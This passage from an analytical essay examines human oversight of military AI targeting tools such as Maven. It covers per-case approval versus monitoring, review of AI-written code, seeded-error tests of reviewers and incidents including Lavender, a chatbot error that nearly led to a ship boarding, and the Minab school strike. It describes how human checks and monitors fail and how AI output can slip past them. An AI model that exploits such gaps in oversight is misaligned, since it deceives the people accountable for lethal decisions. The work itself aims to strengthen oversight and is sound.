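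Detailed logs have drawbacks. Reviewers who know they are being timed may leave a window open for 15 minutes while they do something else. The logs are also sensitive, and privacy law can apply to data about an identifiable reviewer. But without such logs, managers have no good way to answer an engineer who suspects that the review is cursory.

### Should a person approve each case?

Some critics object to individual approval itself. Dickerson calls a human in the loop whose only function is to approve a machine's actions "a design failure". He argues that nobody can concentrate on a job that consists mostly of doing nothing, and that over time operators lose the skills they would need to supervise the system.

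He seems right about people who only click, but his argument applies less to a reviewer who examines independent evidence, sends weak recommendations back and sometimes analyses targets without the software. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats oversight as a job that somebody has to design. Rotating reviewers through unaided analysis could help keep their skills up. The Therac-25 is also a rather extreme case, because its error messages gave operators little to judge by.

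Santoro wants operators to watch for systematic breakdown, such as engagements that drift from the expected pattern, and to leave individual decisions to a system with limits set in advance. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and operators must judge every white van by its movements, timing and surroundings. If those cues are systematic enough to guide a person, he argues, designers can in principle build them into a model. But designers need data that contain the cues, and some information arrives too late to be in any training data. For example, a soldier may have heard that morning that a wedding party has hired white vans.

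Santoro answers the objection that combat is too varied for any dataset by arguing that a stressed operator is unlikely to do better in a situation the model can't handle. That may be true if both must respond immediately, but a reviewer with a few minutes can ask for another drone pass or decline to decide. A model could do the same only if its designers had found a way for it to detect unfamiliar situations and stop.

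Santoro's best argument is about how to balance errors. Any rule for judging vans will miss some attackers or hit some civilians, and he holds that doctrine and rules of engagement, rather than whoever is on shift, should settle how much of each risk to accept. But someone or something still has to check whether a particular van meets the standard, and his case against having a person do it depends on extreme time pressure. That case is convincing when operators have seconds, but much weaker for a list of buildings, when a reviewer has 12 minutes and an extra colleague or two would make it 15.

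Monitoring has its own weaknesses. Dickerson's point about attention applies at least as much to someone who watches a screen for hours in case a pattern changes, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites 1997 research on how such vigilance decays. Santoro would give monitors assistive technology but doesn't explain how they would stay alert. Monitors could also miss a steady fault. In the hypothetical team above, 30 wrong recommendations a day are normal, so a monitor who looks only for drift wouldn't notice them.

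The Pentagon would also have to do the monitoring. KJZZ reports that in the Government Accountability Office's survey, three of ten officials didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system, and six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April 2026, and that the council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon isn't yet in a position to rely on Santoro's idea, though none of this refutes it.

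Rosen and Anderson-Samways defend individual approval on grounds of accountability. They want the Pentagon to designate one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. American rules don't currently require this. The law of war requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, but it doesn't specify a separate approval for each one.

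Santoro answers that responsibility can extend along the whole chain. Military justice already distinguishes mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and he would apply the same distinctions to engineers and procurement officers. That could work for an engineer who ignored a known fault, but less well if ten people each made a small, defensible choice and the result was a strike on a school. Naming one responsible officer would formally settle who is accountable, but if that officer had too little time and a misleading display, the military would have someone to blame without gaining any control. The officer therefore needs the power to refuse and to slow the queue.

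On balance, requiring a person to approve each case is worthwhile when reviewers have minutes or longer and the harm would be irreversible. Monitoring should run alongside it, because a reviewer who sees one case at a time will miss most patterns. When operators have only seconds, a confirmation button adds little, and designers should rely on limits to the weapon's targets, area and running time.

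### Human review of AI-written code

Engineers face a similar problem when AI writes their code. *Accelerated Mission Software* (DoW, 2026), a Pentagon instruction from September 2026, classifies AI-generated code as "unverified input". (DoW is the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense.) It requires human approval for AI-generated changes to safety-critical and security-critical functions. In *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, Harper (2026) interprets the instruction's passage on accountability to mean that personnel could be "on the hook" if things go badly.

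Other AI-written code must go through the same or similar code review and security testing as code that people write, and teams must check it for logical errors, subtle bugs and safety implications before adding it to the codebase. This covers automated tests too, which is sensible. If one model misreads a requirement and then writes both the code and the test, the test may pass because both contain the same mistake.

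The instruction's glossary does not define "safety-critical". Code that releases a weapon clearly qualifies, but a team might treat the confidence score at which Maven draws a box as a display setting. An AI tool could then lower that score from 80% to 60% without anyone having approved the change as safety-critical, and analysts would see many more doubtful targets. An engineer who thinks a function qualifies should get the team to record that before anyone changes it. The paragraph on approval also doesn't require the approver to be someone other than the developer who prompted the AI, so a careful team would add that rule itself.

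Code reviewers, like analysts, can run short of time. The Pentagon's software guidance on Code.mil warns that generative AI shifts developers "from creators to reviewers" and makes verification harder. A developer who used to write 100 lines a day and now approves 2,000 may start approving them without checking them. The same design choices help here. The approver should see the requirement and test results alongside the new code and be able to reject a change easily, and the software should never merge a change just because nobody objected in time.

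The instruction also sets rules for the AI systems that the department fields, and these may matter more to an engineer on a tool like Maven. For each AI-enabled capability, Pentagon organisations must define measurable performance benchmarks, verify them before deployment and monitor them continuously in operation. This requirement is much firmer than the 2021 memo on responsible AI, and it covers decision-support software. But a benchmark may measure only the model, so a team whose model meets its accuracy target could satisfy the requirement even if reviewers approve every recommendation without effectively reviewing it.

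The instruction covers national security systems regardless of cost, but not software that the department funds as research or prototypes, unless it moves into acquisition or operational use. It binds Pentagon organisations directly, so a contractor's engineer again needs to check the contract. DoW components can request exceptions, and War on the Rocks reports that a Barrier Removal Board set up under the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy can waive testing requirements not set by statute. An engineer who finds that an AI-written change to a safety-critical function went in without human approval should ask whether anyone granted an exception. If nobody did, the change broke a binding instruction, and the code history should show when.

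## Testing whether reviewers catch the system's errors

An approval rate alone doesn't show how many of a system's errors reviewers catch. Suppose analysts approve 970 of every 1,000 recommendations from a targeting system. They may have caught every error if 30 recommendations were wrong, but if 200 were wrong, they may have caught only 30 and approved the other 170.

A team can test whether reviewers catch errors by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real outputs and counting how many the reviewers find. Airport security does much the same when its software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

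### Building the test

The best seeded errors come from the system's own record of mistakes, including sound refusals from the log and failures from model testing. If the system tends to confuse fuel trucks with missile launchers, the test should include fuel trucks labeled "launcher". It should also include less obvious faults, such as an image that is two weeks old, coordinates for the building next door, or one intercepted call presented as three sources. Some cases should have a box missing, to test for errors of omission.

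A reviewer needs to be able to find each error with the evidence and time she normally has. A second analyst can check this beforehand by working through the case without the system's answer. If he can't find the mistake, the evidence on the screen has a gap, and it's unfair to count the case against the reviewer.

Reviewers may know that seeded tests take place, but they shouldn't know when, or which cases are false. Someone who knows that a case is a test will look harder at it than at real ones. Small clues can also reveal a test, such as a missing file history or a confidence score that the model never produces. False cases should be infrequent as well. If half of the recommendations are wrong, reviewers soon learn to distrust all of them, which isn't how they treat a system that is nearly always right.

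Planting false targets in a live strike queue would be reckless. Testers can replay an old mission instead, but reviewers will then know that nobody can die and may behave differently. A compromise is to plant errors at an early step of live work, such as among the boxes the system draws around objects in a video. Someone outside the review team keeps a list of the planted errors and removes any false box that a reviewer approves.

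The testers should record at least four things:

- **Errors caught.** Answers of "not enough evidence" need their own count, because they stop the error without identifying it.
- **Correct outputs refused.** A reviewer who refuses everything catches every seeded error and is useless.
- **Time taken** on each case, including which evidence the reviewer opened.
- **Workload**, meaning the length of the queue and how far into the shift the case came.

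The same reviewers should be tested under both light and heavy workloads. In their 2024 paper on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues note that time limits, difficulty, workload and stress can worsen or reduce the bias, so results from a quiet day may not hold during an offensive. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says in IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* that meaningful review is "almost impossible" when AI selects hundreds of targets and time is short. Americans for Responsible Innovation want Congress to guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon engages, with exceptions for urgent defence. A team could test both Shoker's claim and the proposed minimum by running the same seeded cases with limits of five seconds, thirty seconds and five minutes to see where the catch rate drops.

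### How many seeded errors are enough

If a reviewer catches all 29 seeded errors, testers can conclude with 95% confidence that she catches more than 90% of errors. A reviewer who caught only 90% would have a 0.9 to the power 29, or about 4.7%, chance of catching 29 in a row. A worse reviewer would be less likely to do so, and one who caught 80% would succeed about once in 650 attempts. Using 28 errors is not quite enough, because the chance for a 90% reviewer rises to 5.2%, just above the 5% cutoff.

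"95% confidence" describes the test, not the chance that a particular reviewer is good. If a unit tests 20 reviewers who each catch exactly 90% of errors, about one will get a perfect score by luck.

The table gives the number of seeded errors for other claims. The last column assumes that testers seed one recommendation in 50.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Seeded errors, no miss | Seeded errors, one miss | Recommendations to review, no miss |
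|---|---|---|---|
| Catches more than 80% | 14 | 22 | 700 |
| Catches more than 90% | 29 | 46 | 1,450 |
| Catches more than 95% | 59 | 93 | 2,950 |
| Catches more than 99% | 299 | 473 | 14,950 |

A team that reviews 300 recommendations a day would need about five days to test the 90% claim and about 50 days to test the 99% claim. The model may be updated before those 50 days are up, so claims of near-perfect human review will usually go beyond what anyone has tested.

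Before a test starts, testers have to decide how many errors to seed and how many misses to accept. If they keep going after a miss until they get 29 catches in a row, even a reviewer who catches only 90% of errors will eventually pass, after about 200 seeded errors on average. A failed test is also weak evidence that a reviewer is bad. Someone who catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching 29 out of 29, so a team that wants to pass good reviewers should plan a longer test that allows some misses. Comparing catch rates also takes more cases. If reviewers catch 26 of 29 errors on a light day and 20 of 29 on a heavy one, the difference falls just short of the usual 5% standard for ruling out chance.

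These calculations assume that the trials are independent and realistic, and independence is easy to lose. Suppose nine in ten reviewers always spot a decoy tank and one in ten never does, so the unit's average catch rate is 90%. If testers pick one reviewer at random and show her 29 decoys, the chance of a perfect score is also 90%, and the 29 results give no more information about the unit than one would. Testers should spread the errors over several reviewers, shifts and types of mistake, and report the results for each type, since a good average can hide a type that everybody misses.

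Realism is harder to calculate. A score on 29 crude errors supports a claim about crude errors, and no sample size will fix that.

### What experiments on reviewers have found

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

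Participants used an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They completed five practice rounds and then ten scenarios, with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft obscured. In most scenarios, after giving a first answer, they received a recommendation and could keep their answer or change it. The recommendation supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst, with a note that this source had either undergone extensive testing or was still undergoing it. The researchers made about half of the recommendations wrong, at random.

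The main comparison uses the five easier scenarios, in which participants could check the advice against a guide. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). These estimates adjust for age, sex, attitudes to AI, AI background and accuracy during practice. The paper also gives raw rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, which are much lower, apparently because they count every easier scenario with AI advice, even when the advice was right.

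The 8.3% counts only people who changed their answer to follow the AI, so it is not a miss rate. A cadet who misidentified the aircraft by herself and then saw the AI agree would have approved a wrong target without being counted.

The results for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right, are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report it in about 45% of scenarios for both cadets and the public, and conclude that cadets are no better at accepting correct advice. But only about half of the advice was correct, so 45% of all scenarios would mean that people failed to follow roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes many people who already had the right answer and so had no reason to change it. They acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust from confidence in a first answer.

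It is uncertain why the cadets did better. West Point teaches its cadets about AI and military decisions, and the researchers think this helped, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% right during practice against 52% for the public. With two answers to choose from, 52% is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment accounts for some of this difference, but it can't account for the time between the surveys. The public took theirs in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar.

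The public sample came from an earlier experiment, published by Horowitz and Kahn in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Three were in western Europe (Britain, France and Sweden), and the others were Australia, Japan, South Korea, the United States, China and Russia, though in the last two only city-dwellers took part. Kahn and colleagues describe over-reliance as following a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. If that's right, a one-hour introduction to an AI tool could make reviewers worse before longer training makes them better. The newer comparison gives this idea little support, because AI background didn't predict who followed wrong advice. But its sample was much smaller, and the analysis tested for a steady rise or fall, which could miss a rise followed by a fall.

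Neither experiment comes close to a shift on Maven. Nobody's life depended on the answers, which took a median of 12 minutes for the whole cadet survey. Participants never had to notice something that the system had missed. Two features of the design probably made over-reliance look rarer than it would be in service:

- Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst usually sees the software's box first.
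- The advice was wrong about half the time. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a tool that was consistently accurate.

However, a working analyst has more than ten seconds for most targets, other sources to consult and far more practice. These advantages may well outweigh the other differences, but the experiments can't show whether they do. The findings transfer best to quick identifications by junior officers who record their own view first, and they provide little evidence about a tired team with 300 recommendations in its queue.

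These papers offer less evidence on people already in service. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, including a 2025 experiment by Lushenko in the US military, and summarise it as showing that some military groups trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about its use and oversight. Those findings concern attitudes, and someone who supports careful oversight can still approve the wrong target. The West Point researchers want similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, other branches and officers in mid-career or later.

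Field data on Maven has the opposite weakness. It comes from real users and a real system, but the published figures only compare the software with the analysts. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time as of 2024, against 84% for human analysts, according to War on the Rocks. Judging the safeguard requires knowing what share of Maven's mistakes analysts catch when they review its output. An analyst who scores 84% alone might do better with Maven's help, or worse because she accepts its wrong labels. The figures also predate the war with Iran, and the gap may have closed since.

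### Who tests military AI

Programme teams and contractors test a system while they develop it, and the armed services then run operational tests with real users in realistic conditions. A seeded-error test fits naturally into the operational tests. In 1983, Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which sits above the services (MeriTalk, *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*). Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) says Congress did so because of concerns that the services weren't testing weapons adequately and that Congress wasn't getting the information it needed.

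Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office sharply on 27 May 2025. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limited it to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within seven days. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law didn't require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

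Estimates of the cut range from about half to about three-quarters, partly because sources use different baselines. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) starts from 126 authorised civilian posts, while an official told DefenseScoop that 94 people, 82 of them civilians, worked there before the cut. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), citing GAO figures, reports that staffing had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025.

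The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. Some programmes left because they had finished testing, merged or ended, so the loss of oversight is smaller than the drop suggests. But in February 2026 the list included only 15 of the roughly 110 projects on one fast-track route to the field, and staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required testing.

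In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), GAO found that a reorganisation had reduced the capacity of the office that oversees weapons testing. Staff told the auditors that each of them now covered more programmes, often outside their own field. The auditors concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults, though they did not confirm a case of this. GAO also asked whether Congress needs explicit rules to ensure that the office oversees fast-track and classified programmes.

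A missile rarely changes after it is tested, but a general-purpose AI model may change every few months, and reviewers who learned the old model's mistakes may miss the new one's. According to War on the Rocks, the operational test office hasn't adapted its methods to such models. The Pentagon's responsible-AI office, which does much of the assurance work in practice, started to build clearer test processes in the spring of 2026 and then lost staff. The auditors think the Pentagon is unlikely to fill those vacancies, KJZZ reports. NSPM-11, the president's June order on AI, calls for standard test methods but doesn't name an office to provide the assurance or fund the work.

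The department therefore relies on benchmarks from the companies that sell the models. Even an honestly run benchmark can leave out the reviewer, because the vendor usually has no access to the unit's analysts, screens or workload.

Outsiders now have less chance to check because the operational test office has put its annual reports, public for years, behind a login that requires a Pentagon access card. An official told Federal News Network that the department made the change because adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That concern is plausible, since AI is good at combining scattered facts. But Warren and Representative Donald Norcross argue that publication helps get critical faults fixed before they hurt service members, and the law requires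 the office to publish the reports online. POGO, a watchdog group, keeps an archive of the older reports and oversight lists, so an engineer without a card can still see how the office used to describe a failed test.

### Shanahan's complaint and the Pentagon's answer

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and former director of Project Maven, has questioned whether the rush to deploy AI is compromising rigorous testing, according to an IBTimes UK article that summarises his remarks from a BBC report. The article also reports the Pentagon's defence of its pace. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era".

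Shanahan, hardly an opponent of military AI, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test AI or other software that needs continuous updates. He also says that nobody is better at testing than the American services. On this view, the Pentagon has the skill but hasn't yet organised it around software that keeps changing.

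The Pentagon's case is better than Michael's slogan. In November 2025 Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Troops who wait years for a proven system have to fight without it, and some may die as a result. Announcing the department's AI strategy in remarks carried by The Washington Times (2026), he said the department could no longer wait a decade for contractors to deliver a perfect system.

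That argument is strong against a ten-year programme but weak against a five-day test. For a decision-support tool, it also isn't clear that accepting more acquisition risk would reduce operational risk, as Hegseth wants. If testers miss a fault, an analyst has 12 minutes to find it on her screen, and if she doesn't, the acquisition risk becomes an operational one. War on the Rocks adds that skimping on evaluation can slow adoption, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped and work around it.

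The West Point experiment also found that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the source of the advice had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%), although the advice was no more accurate. Future officers apparently take claims about testing seriously, as they should. But a claim based on a vendor's benchmark may make them less careful without good reason.

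Shanahan seems right that the Pentagon's capacity for independent testing has fallen behind its deployments. Hardly anyone outside the programmes has the numbers to tell whether reviewers catch fewer errors as a result. The January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, which is tight but leaves time for a test with 29 seeded errors. An engineer can propose adding this test to the project's own test plan without waiting for the operational test office. Someone outside the team should choose the errors, since developers who want to meet the deadline will be tempted to pick easy ones.

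## How human review has failed in use

Most of the evidence on how human review works in use comes from incidents, because experiments reveal little about tired reviewers in a real war. Incidents can show how review fails but not how often, since failures are more likely than successes to become public. A strike on the wrong building can reach the newspapers, but when a reviewer rejects a bad target, the only record may be a line in a classified log.

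### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both defend against aircraft and missiles by tracking them on radar and guiding missiles to hit them. Both let the crew choose how much to automate. In the semi-automatic setting, which keeps a human in the loop, the system picks out threats and an operator decides whether to fire. In the automatic setting, the system fires at anything that meets set criteria unless an operator halts it.

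During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. The operators worked from radar tracks that the system could label as friendly, unknown or hostile. They could check a label against the track's position, speed and electronic emissions, and against the reply from Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio system for identifying aircraft. They had to be quick. Army guidance from 2002 described the time for deciding whether to engage a ballistic missile as "very limited".

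In their paper on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, which required an operator to confirm the engagement. The operator confirmed it for a track that the system had misidentified, so human review did not stop the missile.

Kahn and colleagues put much of the blame on how the Army ran Patriot. Army guidance made the automatic mode the default, and critics said its training drilled crews by rote when they needed practice in judgment. Crews had also come to trust Patriot after its success in the 1991 Gulf War. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that a series of human and machine failures had led to the shootings. It criticised Patriot's displays and software as well as its procedures.

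The Navy ran Aegis differently, with several qualified sailors helping to identify each track. They could do this by hand even when the system was in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the IFF equipment might be faulty and advised crews to send as many aircraft as possible to look at a silent contact. But the same passage told crews who were short of time to assume that the contact was an enemy, so a friendly aircraft with a broken radio would have been in danger from the Navy too.

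Human judgment also failed in 1988, when the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Later analysis found that Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and there had been intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend.

The comparison supports Kahn and colleagues' claim that organisations can use similar technology in very different ways. It doesn't show which approach is safer, because that would require knowing how many friendly and civilian aircraft each system tracked without incident. The Vincennes killed about a hundred times as many people as the two Patriot shootdowns, but mainly because its target was an airliner.

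### Lavender

According to the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call, the Israeli army used software called Lavender to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’* that the army had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza this way. +972 Magazine (2024) drew on six Israeli intelligence officers, whom it identified only by initials.

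These officers said that early in the war the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why the software had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. In a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), one of them said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and usually spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Common Dreams reported that another officer, B., also described checks of a few seconds.

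The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) cites +972's figure of 10% for Lavender's error rate. If the software marked 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 5 of those 100 were women, a reviewer who checked only whether each target was male would reject the 5 women and approve the 95 wrongly marked men. At 20 seconds per name, she could review 180 names an hour. Spending 15 minutes on each would not help if she still checked only the target's sex, because that check can't identify a man whom the software has wrongly marked as a militant.

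The 10% figure is inexact because it depends on who counts as a militant. An army could lower it by widening the definition, without removing anyone from the list.

The army confirms that its intelligence officers use AI but says that the output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. It has also described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, denied that it uses AI to identify militants, and said that its rules require analysts to verify each target independently. The claim that people make the decisions is compatible with the officers' account, in which a person spent 20 seconds approving a name. The two accounts conflict mainly over whether analysts did the independent verification. Nothing made public since has settled that, and the officers remain the main source for both the 20 seconds and the 10%. Approval logs could quickly settle the 20-second figure,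 but the army hasn't released any.

### The Chinese cargo ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because a false intelligence report claimed it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. CNN reported this on 18 September, and Schuler summarised it the same day in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026). CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command of the analyst involved answered its request for comment.

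Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which other officials treated like any other. Two of the four sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board and that military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, found that AI had helped produce it and called off the boarding.

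The analyst had a better chance than later readers to catch the error that the first use of AI introduced. The analyst knew that the conclusion came from a chatbot and could presumably have compared it with the manifest information. The second use of AI made the error look like an analyst's work, so the officials who received the report saw a familiar format and nothing to suggest that they should check it more carefully than usual.

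Human review did work in the end, but only at the last stage, and the public accounts don't explain what prompted the second look. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that nobody has disclosed what earlier checks took place or whether the analyst knew of the mistake. How much time the analyst had is also unknown. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government tool. The cargo matters because an analyst working alone might have made the same mistake if the ship was carrying industrial parts that also have nuclear uses, but this is much less likely if it was carrying rice.

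One source said the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident. It also relays a more worrying claim from CNN's sources, that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching them in targeting.

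### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

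The error began in a military database that still listed the school's site as part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. The school and the base shared a compound in 2013, but satellite images from 2016 showed a fence between them and a separate school entrance. By 2018, images also showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

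In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon's target-development platform had displayed warnings that some records were years out of date and needed checking. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved strikes anyway, and two said they did so for "expediency". A senior officer had to approve a flagged target before it could be added to the strike list, according to Antena 3's *CNN*, a Romanian account of the story. Analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, adds that this left fixed sites like the school largely unverified.

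In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation who said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven Smart System, because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* also reports Palantir's reply. The company said that nothing pointed to a failure of its software, and that neither the data itself nor the task of spotting flaws in the intelligence was its responsibility.

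The two accounts seem to conflict, because in one the software gave warnings and in the other it did not give warnings that people expected. They may concern different software or different people. Commanders may have overridden warnings about a record's age on the target-development platform, while lower-level staff assumed that Maven would detect a school. The Pentagon's full report might explain the difference, but it does not appear to be public as of early December 2026.

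Reviewers had little time. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the target-list work that used to take hours. Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have caught the error, but none reviewed the site. Central Command had cut its team of these specialists from ten people to one, though SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that it later refilled a handful of the posts.

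None of this shows that AI chose the school or that Maven malfunctioned. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also stresses that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided on the attack by itself. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The reporting supports the narrower claim that people left a check to software that didn't perform it, and that AI helped them work at a speed that made them less likely to check for themselves. Even this claim depends on anonymous officials' descriptions of an unpublished investigation, though the officials were close to it.

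After the strike, Palantir added a tool that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. It has reportedly found some anomalies. If the company could build this within months, the check was probably feasible before the war. But even a good tool would have missed the 2019 note unless somebody had connected the two systems.

### What an engineer could have seen

The same few faults recur in these cases. An engineer with access to the right code and logs could have detected most of them before anyone was hurt.

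| How review failed | Where it happened | Could an engineer have seen it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Patriot crews confirmed misidentified tracks; Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence | Yes, by comparing what users think the software checks with what it does check |
| Lack of time | Checks of 20 seconds on Lavender, as officers describe them; more than 1,000 targets in a day in Iran | Yes, from approval times in the logs or from the planned workload |
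| Lost provenance (no record of where a claim came from) | A chatbot's finding in a standard report; a note about the school outside the main database | Yes, if reports have no field for AI use or two databases have no connection |
| Options filtered out | Lavender's lists, which officers could adopt without seeing the raw intelligence | Yes, and often only an engineer could |
| Blame without power | Patriot crews who followed the Army's default settings and training | Partly, because software permissions are visible but pressure from superiors usually isn't |

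These faults need different remedies. Extra time helps a reviewer who has something to check, but an official reading the ship report could have spent an hour on it and found nothing wrong. The official needed to know that the finding came from a chatbot and to see what the chatbot had based it on.

Minab may also involve the opposite of over-reliance, since according to CNN, commanders disregarded correct warnings from a machine. Much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets was more than ten years old, so the warnings may have been very common. If 600 of 1,000 targets carried the same warning, a commander in a hurry could not hold them all back or tell which 20 mattered most, so he might well approve them all. An engineer could have counted the warnings before the war and proposed a more selective one, such as a separate alert for any old record within 200 metres of a school or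 hospital on a current map.

### Options the reviewer never sees

Software often narrows the options before a person sees them. Aegis has a function called Drop-Track, which removes radar tracks from the display when they meet set criteria for false tracks, such as those caused by weather. This is useful because a crew that had to check every rain cloud could miss a missile. But if the criteria are wrong, the software can remove a real aircraft from the screen, and the crew can't question the removal of a track they don't see.

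The same problem can affect a list of strike options. In a hypothetical case, software finds 12 ways to hit a rocket launcher parked near some houses and shows the commander the three fastest. An option with a smaller warhead would spare the houses but take 40 minutes longer, so it ranks fifth. The commander studies the three options and picks the one that endangers the fewest civilians. The log records a human decision, and everything on the screen was accurate, but whoever chose to show only the three fastest options had already ruled out the safest one.

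A test with seeded errors wouldn't reveal this, because the screen contains no error to find. More training would help the commander only if it taught him to ask for options he can't see. The engineer can see the ranking formula and the cutoff in the code, so she can run 100 old cases and count how often the option with the lowest estimated civilian harm fell below the cutoff. If it happened in 2 cases, the filter may be acceptable, but if it happened in 30, the commander should know before he relies on the list.

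The ship incident may have involved a similar loss. A manifest can be ambiguous, and an analyst working alone might have listed several possible explanations for an entry. The report that reached commanders gave only one, and they could not tell whether the chatbot had left out others.

A system that draws on as many sources as Maven does needs filters. A commander may have good reasons to set them for speed, such as a launcher that is about to fire, but that decision should be the commander's and shouldn't depend on a default value that a programmer picked to reduce clutter on the screen.

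### Blame without power

A reviewer can also bear responsibility for a decision that other people have largely made. The Patriot operators were at fault in the narrow sense that they confirmed the wrong tracks, but they hadn't written the classification rules, designed the displays or made automatic mode the default, and the Army had taught them to fire quickly. A researcher quoted by Kahn and colleagues described Patriot operators as only "nominally in control".

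The analyst in the ship case had more power. As far as anyone knows, nothing prevented the analyst from checking the chatbot's answer, and the military can reasonably expect people to take responsibility for reports they send up the chain of command. The officials who received the report had less opportunity to catch the mistake because its format looked normal. If the boarding had gone ahead, they would still have shared the blame for trusting the report.

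On CNN's account, the senior commanders who approved the Minab strike don't fit this description, because they had a warning, a rule that required their approval and the authority to refuse. The junior staff who prepared targets in minutes had much less control over the pace. It was also unclear who was responsible for checking the age of the intelligence. Some staff apparently thought that Maven did it, while Palantir maintains that finding such faults was not its job, so it is quite possible that each side left the check to the other and nobody did it.

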